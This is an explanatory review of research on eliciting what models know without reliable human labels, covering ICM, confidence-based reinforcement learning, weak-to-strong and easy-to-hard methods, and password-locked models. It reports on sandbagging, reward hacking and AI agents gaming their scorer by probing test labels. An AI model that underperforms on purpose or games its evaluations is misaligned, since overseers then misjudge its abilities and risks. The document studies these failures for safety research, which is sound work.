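The judge was the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus. Its scores measure how closely each assistant's answers match what Anthropic's preference training rewards, which may differ from what users would prefer or experts would find correct. If that reward model learned from human comparisons, as production reward models usually do, then human preferences still determined how this experiment measured success, though they did not determine the training labels.

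The labelling procedure also differed from the search described above. A comparison of two chat responses can run to thousands of tokens, so the model cannot read hundreds of them in one prompt. Wen and colleagues first had the model label every pair without examples. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in and changed the others to agree with it. They then split the data into several parts and relabelled each part using a copy of the model trained on all the others. Repeating this for several rounds should make the labels predictable from one another.

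This version has no random starting labels, no falling temperature and no step that rejects a change. It starts with zero-shot labels on every example, a starting point that had often trapped the original search. The assistant is therefore evidence for repeated self-labelling with consistency checks, but only indirect evidence for the search that produced the benchmark results.

Results for the reward models themselves are less favourable to self-generated labels. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response comparisons, accuracy with 5,000 self-labelled pairs was 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These reward models beat ones trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Compared with 5,000 human labels, self-generated labels were slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. On two hard parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models were close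 to guessing, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Good human labels can evidently add something that even the stronger model's own labels lack.

The first version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Haiku for the assistant and reported a clearer advantage over human supervision. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons, trained an initial reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. After 20,000 episodes, the resulting assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one, as judged by the production reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

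Both assistants in that experiment were weak, though. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained for much longer, on more data and with a better reward model, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. The two experimental reward models came from the older Claude 3 Haiku, a mismatch that Wen and colleagues call an oversight. The revised experiment removed the mismatch and used a stronger model and a longer run. The unsupervised assistant then lost its overall advantage and tied with the human-supervised one.

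### Simpler methods and failed replications

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter. On the same four tasks, they tested low-compute methods that leave out the mutual predictability score. The simplest takes the model's zero-shot predictions, resolves contradictions in favor of the more confident prediction, and fine-tunes on the result. On GSM8K and Alpaca, it almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels.

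Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the examples for its next round of predictions. They first used zero-shot predictions as the examples in 8-example prompts. They then used the new predictions either as the 128 examples in a longer prompt or, after another round, as labels for fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, each round brought the model closer to its performance with golden examples. On author gender, one round was enough to match that performance, and further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points.

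Bootstrapping does not score the set of labels as a whole, but it may improve their coherence indirectly, since each new label has to fit the examples before it in the prompt. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and argues that ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models all maximise it, exactly or approximately. In this theory, maximising coherence works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the true data. That would explain why several methods do about equally well on tasks that base models mostly understand, but it gives no reason to expect success on tasks they understand poorly.

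The difference between golden labels and self-generated ones was larger with more data. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on golden labels for all of these examples improved accuracy by about 10 points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. The collapse occurred when the model relabelled its training data between updates, so errors in each round affected the next. Labelling the data only once prevented the collapse, but the methods that used examples in the prompt still gained nothing from the larger sets.

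Matching the performance of golden labels at 2,000 examples therefore does not mean matching the best performance that golden labels can produce. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets, and they could not get it to work reliably even on small ones. Using the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, they found that the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 claims. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at peak accuracy would help, but identifying the peak requires correct labels.

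The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem because the consistency rule comes from the golden labels and leaks information about them. Each question in the dataset comes with several answers, and Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule, as Wen and colleagues applied it, forces two answers to a question to have the same label exactly when their golden labels agree. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. If all the listed answers are false, the model must label them all true or all false, so recognizing one obviously wrong answer is enough to label the rest correctly. Nobody has measured how much this adds to ICM's 90.9%, but TruthfulQA is also where ICM had its largest lead over CCS.

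ICM also requires a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues report 2.0 to 3.9 search steps per label for sets of 128 claims, but in each step the model must score every claim labelled so far. For 128 claims, that averages about 64 scorings per step, and the total number of scorings grows with the square of the number of claims. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 processors to label 256 claims with Llama 3.1 70B, while bootstrapping with prompts of up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

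These findings weaken the case for ICM as an algorithm more than they weaken the case for unsupervised elicitation. If anything, the success of simpler methods makes it more plausible that the base models already had the relevant abilities. It also shows that the benchmarks were easy. The training sets were roughly balanced, each claim had an objective answer, and no other feature was more salient than the intended one. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the simple methods did significantly worse on datasets without these advantages.

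### Reinforcement learning on the model's own confidence

All the methods above produce labels for a classifier or reward model. Developers can also skip the labels and reward a model for answers in which it is confident. In Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution p is from a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary:

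self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p) = average of −(1/V) Σ log(V · p(v))

where V is the size of the vocabulary and the sum runs over every token v in it. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The method, called Intuitor, puts this number in place of the correctness reward in GRPO, with seven answers to each problem.

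Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 maths problems. They compared Intuitor with GRPO using correct answers, and with a version that treats the most common of the model's own answers as correct. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, and CRUXEval whether it can predict their output. All scores are percentages:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
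|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, voting worked almost as well as using the correct answers, and self-certainty was a few points behind. On code, which none of these runs trained on, self-certainty did best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty encourages better reasoning because it rewards the whole text, not only the final answer.

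Such training probably elicits skills the model already has. With a chat prompt, the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems before training and 71.1% afterwards. Confidence scores contain no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do it. Much of the gain may come from the model no longer responding to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, as it did before training.

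In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) minimise entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. They do this by fine-tuning the model on its own outputs, by using negative entropy as a reward, or by adjusting the logits during generation without training. They report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the entropy reward matched or beat versions trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, an entropy reward led to collapse, while a self-certainty reward did not.

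The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for entropy rewards to be informative. The base model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the given problems. Power sampling depends on the same conditions but leaves the model unchanged, whereas training changes the model that supplies the confidence scores.

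### Why the gains turn into losses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what happens when a model trains on its own majority vote. If the most common answer has probability p, then one round of training to the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β raises it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction, and if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. He et al. extend the argument to confidence and entropy rewards, and conclude that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution.

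The experiments mostly used Qwen3 1.7B and a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of samples mostly affected when this happened. Even with the most stable settings tested, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

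The way it failed depended on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short.
- Rewards based on average entropy made the model repeat itself.

To see whether training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with an entropy reward. The model's top answer switched between right and wrong on only 3 of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

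Over 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while training on many shifts its behaviour as a whole. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a similar mathematical account, in which problems affect one another through a shared parameter. When a test has few questions, one can therefore train on the questions themselves. Training on a test of 40 competition problems improved performance on that test and on another one without collapse.

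The early gains are harder to interpret because training on mostly wrong labels can also raise a model's scores. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained it on those answers. Its scores on two other sets of competition problems still improved. As with random rewards, the labels can't have taught the model anything correct about the problems it trained on. The training may have strengthened general habits, such as giving the answer in the right format, which help on problems where the model's confidence is a better guide to the correct answer.

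Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. A developer could therefore use a short run without labels to choose a base model, using less than a fifth of the tokens that the full training runs need. The Llama 3.1 8B base model collapsed within 40 steps and the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model within 200, so results on Qwen may not apply to other models.

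Zhao and colleagues had found that the reward could fail in a different way. When they scored answers with a frozen copy of the base model, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to end each answer with an easy problem that it had already solved. This raised the average confidence, but accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this, but He and colleagues' results suggest that it does not prevent slower degradation in longer runs.

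### Bringing in a second opinion

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as running a program or checking a proof. They also tried having the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model's accuracy rose well above that of a model trained on an entropy reward. It began to exploit its own checker around step 200, but the checker's accuracy then recovered. Qwen3 1.7B Base learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both. A model may therefore need some earlier post-training before it can supervise itself this way.

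Neither checking nor voting suits ordinary writing, and a model's confidence is a doubtful guide to quality. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding confidence pushes models towards common, formulaic text, and proposes a correction.

Cross-model entropy replaces the model's own confidence with that of another model. In Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a separate verifier reads each answer, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives it. An answer that the verifier finds unsurprising earns more. On average, the surprise equals

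E[−log π_verifier] = KL(π ‖ π_verifier) + H(π)

where π is the model in training and H(π) is its entropy. Minimising the surprise therefore makes the model's answers more like the verifier's and also less varied.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, without using its preference labels. In comparisons judged by two language models, the trained models beat their starting versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time. The smallest Qwen base model had the highest win rate, 71.4%, compared with 58.0% when it was trained on its own confidence. A verifier with random weights gave 55.8% in a related test, so a small part of the gain does not depend on what the verifier has learned.

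The trained base models were still far behind the official instruction-tuned versions, winning 6.5% to 34.0% of comparisons with them. An OLMo model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning came closer. It won 44.0% of comparisons with a version trained by DPO, a result Gorbett and Shirazi describe as matching DPO. Against a common reference model, it won 36.2% of comparisons and the DPO version won 37.6%.

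The verifier in the main experiments was an instruction-tuned Gemma model from Google. Its post-training had already shaped which answers it assigns high probability to, so cross-model entropy can pass on another developer's preference training as well as knowledge from pretraining. The method saves the cost of new labels, but a developer who wanted to avoid the errors in human judgement would have to check whether the verifier had learned them in its own training.

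## Finding the intended concept when human labels are weak or absent

Methods such as CCS and ICM search for coherent labels, but they tend to find whichever coherent concept is most salient to the model, which may not be the intended one.

Wen and colleagues built a test that their own method, ICM, was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. Labels that followed the sun rule would probably have scored well on mutual predictability, since a model can pick up such a simple rule from examples. But labels that followed how the model already judged poems would have scored well too, and nothing in the task favoured the sun rule over them.

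Real preferences can be just as arbitrary. A company may want its assistant to answer in two sentences, or never to recommend a competitor's product. The model cannot infer such preferences by making its own judgements consistent, so someone has to specify them.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

Human labels can rule out many unintended concepts, but not those that agree with every label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a hard case of this kind in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose a model guards a jewel in a vault. Developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from the model's internal activations. To get training labels, they show people camera footage and ask whether the jewel is still there.

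This training could produce an honest reporter, which outputs the model's own information about the jewel, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that instead.

| Situation | Human label | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel in place, footage accurate | Present | Present | Present |
| Jewel stolen, footage accurate | Gone | Gone | Gone |
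| Jewel stolen, photograph held in front of the camera | Present | Gone | Present |

If the training data contains cases that people label incorrectly, the human simulator fits the labels better than the honest reporter. If developers leave those cases out, both reporters fit equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Consistency checks are little help either, since a person's beliefs about the vault can also be consistent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) cites this as a reason to worry that a superhuman model will learn to imitate its human supervisors instead of giving its best predictions.

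Researchers have tried two ways to add a little supervision. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor labels the hard task but makes mistakes. In easy-to-hard generalization, people label only easier tasks, which they can label reliably. Both approaches rely on what the strong model learned in pretraining to make up for the wrong or missing labels.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

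Nobody has a superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, and treated its score as the ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

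PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would score 60% and have a PGR of zero.

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins:

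| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
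| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Another 10 to 20 points |

The remedy for the language tasks was an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. This is similar to entropy minimisation, so it also depends on the student's confidence being a good indicator of correctness. When the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor, the extra term had little effect or hurt performance.

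For chess, the models formed a chain from small to large with two intermediate sizes, and each model supervised the next larger one. This method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Reward modelling is the task closest to preference training, since the student has to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred. Burns and colleagues improved the results by first fine-tuning the student to predict the text of all the responses, without the preferences. When they also stopped training at the best point, which takes correct labels to identify, the PGR reached 30% to 40%. They did not establish why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. One possible reason is that raters follow guidelines and habits that a base model is unlikely to have learned.

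In reward modelling with a large gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to imitate the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 points to the PGR. Yet larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the base model and 78% after the weak fine-tuning, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels.

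Burns and colleagues give two reasons why these results may overstate how well the method works. First, their student models had no special training in predicting the errors of small language models, whereas any model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people will say. A human simulator may therefore be much easier to learn than a simulator of a small model. Second, the pretraining text probably contained human answers to questions like those in the tests. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt were often nearly as good as fine-tuning, so the abilities can't have been very hard to elicit. In a separate experiment on images, a strong model pretrained without classification labels still did much better than the weak classifier that supervised it, which slightly reduces the concern about pretraining data.

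Theory gives similar reasons for caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model needs to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the strong model must not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

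### Methods found by AI agents

In 2026 the largest reported advance on this problem came from AI agents, as described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

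Several of the agents' methods combine weak labels with the unsupervised techniques described earlier. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.93, trains a CCS probe on the student and uses the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two groups is true. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agree, and refines it by rewarding judgements that stay confident and consistent when the two responses swap places.

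Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using Bayes' rule. It combines each label with the base model's estimate of which response is better, so the correction can be only as good as that estimate. Suppose the base model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, the supervisor prefers B, and supervisors are right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, which gives A a 73% chance of being better and overturns the weak label. If the base model had given A a 50% chance, the weights would have been 0.20 and 0.30, and the supervisor's choice of B would have stood.

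This dependence mattered when the researchers tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found the base model's preferences between responses too weak to correct many labels, though they suspect a better way of eliciting those preferences would help. They also tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. The best method worked on both. The other relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions and failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

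The figure of 0.97 also calls for caution. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the researchers consider their test set effectively a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out which were correct, without using the supervisor or the student.

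Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed up with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which they had agents reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They contrast these failures with eliciting latent knowledge, which they class as hard to supervise. An agent can test thousands of ideas against a score, but nobody has a trustworthy score for knowledge that people cannot check.

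### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalization avoids wrong labels by keeping to questions that people can answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it mainly on the base version of Llama 2 70B, with school science, high-school and college science, grade-school maths and general-knowledge questions. They used six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, and one based on models. They then compared the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no examples:

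supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap. This measure uses the strong model's own zero-shot score as its baseline, whereas PGR uses the supervisor's score. The choice of baseline matters because a strong model with no training can already be far better than its weak supervisor.

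Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, whether the researchers put about ten of them in a prompt, trained a linear probe or fine-tuned an adapter on 160. The share stayed near 100% on the high-school and college questions for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard the test question is. They also tried trivial examples in the same format as the test. Results varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was learning more than the format.

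When labeled hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. The same was true on the high-school and college questions when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, while prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues could measure this only because people had answered the college questions. They warn that the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, and that the models may have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

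Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reach a less hopeful conclusion: neither easy nor hard training data brought consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance with a question of difficulty 3. A statistical procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the answers together.

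The team divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model ended up doing worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range onwards. Training on school science questions barely changed performance, whatever the difference in difficulty. On grade-school maths, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models hardly any.

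Differences between the two studies probably explain much of their disagreement. Kordi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, in which earlier post-training may already have elicited most of what a few examples could bring out. They then trained all the parameters for five epochs, which can damage abilities as well as reveal them. Their baseline is the score before training, and they do not report how a model trained on one difficulty group does on new questions of the same difficulty. So when training on easy questions fails to help on hard ones, it is unclear whether training on hard questions would have done any better.

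They also measured how difficult questions were for models. Most human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with this, and some negatively, so they are poor predictors of where a model will do badly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for the length of answers to competition maths problems. But human difficulty is the relevant kind for easy-to-hard training, because the method is meant for questions that people cannot label. The study shows that transfer can fail when a question is much harder for the model, which developers would have no easy way to notice.

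### Stress tests with misleading features

Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets for testing unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. Each dataset lacks one advantage of the usual benchmarks: a salient truth, balanced training data, or questions the model could answer. They tested prompting and linear probes on Llama 3.1 base models, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

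One experiment tested misleading features by giving the model a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem and asking which was more correct. When the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and putting it in a different tense changed them by less than 2. It's understandable that the model gives weight to a professor's opinion, which is often good evidence in ordinary text, but a method that follows that opinion is not much use for checking it.

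The failures were clearer on LIAR, a set of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better than factual accuracy for every method except a group that combines many probes. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge to judge many of these statements, but that alone would produce labels unrelated to politics.

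Results on online comments were similar. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The prompts for both datasets named the intended concept in plain words, so a clear description is not always enough to elicit it.

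### Rare threats

People who look for malicious code have mostly harmless code to train on. Such one-sided data can be a problem for CCS, which subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions. In the earlier example, ending in "Yes" added 5 and being false subtracted 1. If every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" version has a value of 4, and subtracting the average of 4 removes the part that depends on truth. On GSM8K, however, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, though they did considerably worse when all were right.

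Canavan and colleagues then used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87. Because this probe learns only from statements about numbers, the mix of safe and malicious commands cannot affect it. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, while CCS with balanced training data reached 0.75.

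Performance was already low with balanced data, which a post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes to salient features such as answer length. The dataset also has a flaw that could have helped the methods. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method might have done well by recognising that model's style.

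### Questions without a right answer

A useful method should also have low confidence when the model cannot know the answer or when there isn't one. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted extreme scores for the maths and intermediate ones for the politics, and measured

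relative confidence = ½ · Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

with the two kinds of claim in equal numbers. Suppose both have the same average score, and the variance of the maths scores is 4. If the political scores also have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 2/4, or 50%. If the political scores cluster more tightly, with a variance of 1, the total variance is 2.5 and relative confidence rises to 80%.

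No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS largely learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting treated the political claims as ordinary facts and, according to the post, ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. An evaluator who saw only the maths results would have thought the method reliable. If developers used such labels to train an assistant, they could give it a political position that nobody chose.

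### Combining several weak signals

Combining unsupervised methods with labels on easy examples might offset the weaknesses of each. Unsupervised methods find concepts that matter in the hard data, and easy labels could rule out the irrelevant ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard examples and a supervised loss on easy ones.

They also combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. One version adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the group so far on at least half the examples. If most probes follow political leaning, the group will therefore follow it too. Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labels.

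No method did well on all three challenges. Combinations of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR, but similar combinations did not avoid toxicity in the online comments. Cluster normalisation had helped CCS ignore an added opinion in earlier work, but it did not noticeably improve accuracy when the professor's opinion appeared in the maths prompts.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so their results don't cover ICM in its full form or the methods found by AI agents. The tests also mixed maths with politics, which is unrealistic and made it easy to separate the claims by source. Other choices made the tests easier for the methods. For the unsupervised probes, the researchers used correct labels to decide which direction meant "true", and they chose the layer on which CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems. None of the tests involved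 a model that deliberately interferes with elicitation.

### Why nobody may notice a failure

Developers who have correct labels can detect a bad classifier by its low test score. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where no such labels exist, so the same failure may go undetected. For example, labels that follow political leaning can be confident, consistent and easy to predict from one another, so they can score as well as true labels on the quantities these methods maximise. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using elicitation to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method tracks something other than lawbreaking, its users may find out only after serious harm.

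Good results on standard benchmarks are only weak evidence that a method will work in practice, because those benchmarks lack the features that cause the failures. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on data that resembles the intended use, with the same kinds of distractions, imbalances and unanswerable questions. Developers could also hide cases with known answers among the real ones. This would expose a probe that follows the professor's opinion, as long as the professor is wrong in some of those cases. A human simulator would still pass, because it gives the right answer whenever the people who wrote the test knew it.

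## Drawing out abilities a model withholds

The methods described so far assume that a model's outputs or activations reflect its knowledge. People who test models for dangerous abilities can't rely on that assumption. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the results help them decide which safeguards it needs. A score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a developer who elicits too little of that ability will underestimate the risk and may release the model with too few safeguards.

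In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks the model to translate as a professional translator would is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability. Even after a thousand reasonable prompts have failed, an evaluator can't rule out that another one would work.

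### Why a capable model may score badly

A model may fail to show an ability because the prompt is poor, and the flaw can be subtler than a stray space or a missing example. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

A model may also withhold an ability because it was trained to refuse. Evaluators can usually see refusals in the transcripts. Several studies that Greenblatt and colleagues cite found that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes safety training.

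A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines it as strategic underperformance that depends on the context, which separates it from refusal and ordinary failure. The paper cites work by Meinke and colleagues in which models sandbagged in controlled settings without being instructed to.

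A model's score sometimes reveals sandbagging. When Niyigaba and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B an incentive to answer badly, it got 6.5% of a set of multiple-choice science questions right, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. To score so far below chance, the model must have had some way of identifying the right answers. But the score would not reveal sandbagging by a model that answers as a weaker one would.

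### Password-locked models

To compare elicitation methods, researchers need models with hidden abilities that they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by fine-tuning strong models to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model from the Pythia family. The password shows how well the locked model can perform. The team then tried to restore that performance without using the password, mostly by fine-tuning on correct demonstrations:

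| Task | Strong model | Problems | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 3,837 | Close to full performance, with most of the gain often from one example |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek Math 7B | 12,500 | Close to full performance, with most of the gain often from one example |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 3,726 | Fast improvement, but a large gap remained |
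| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | 15,439 | Close to full performance after a few hundred examples |

One example can't teach a model to program, so the coding result is a clear case of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution.

Unlocking also spread between domains. Training on 512 demonstrations from one domain, such as one branch of mathematics, usually restored performance across all the locked domains about as well as training on 512 demonstrations from the full range. This worked even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Training on a domain that was not used in the locking was not very effective.

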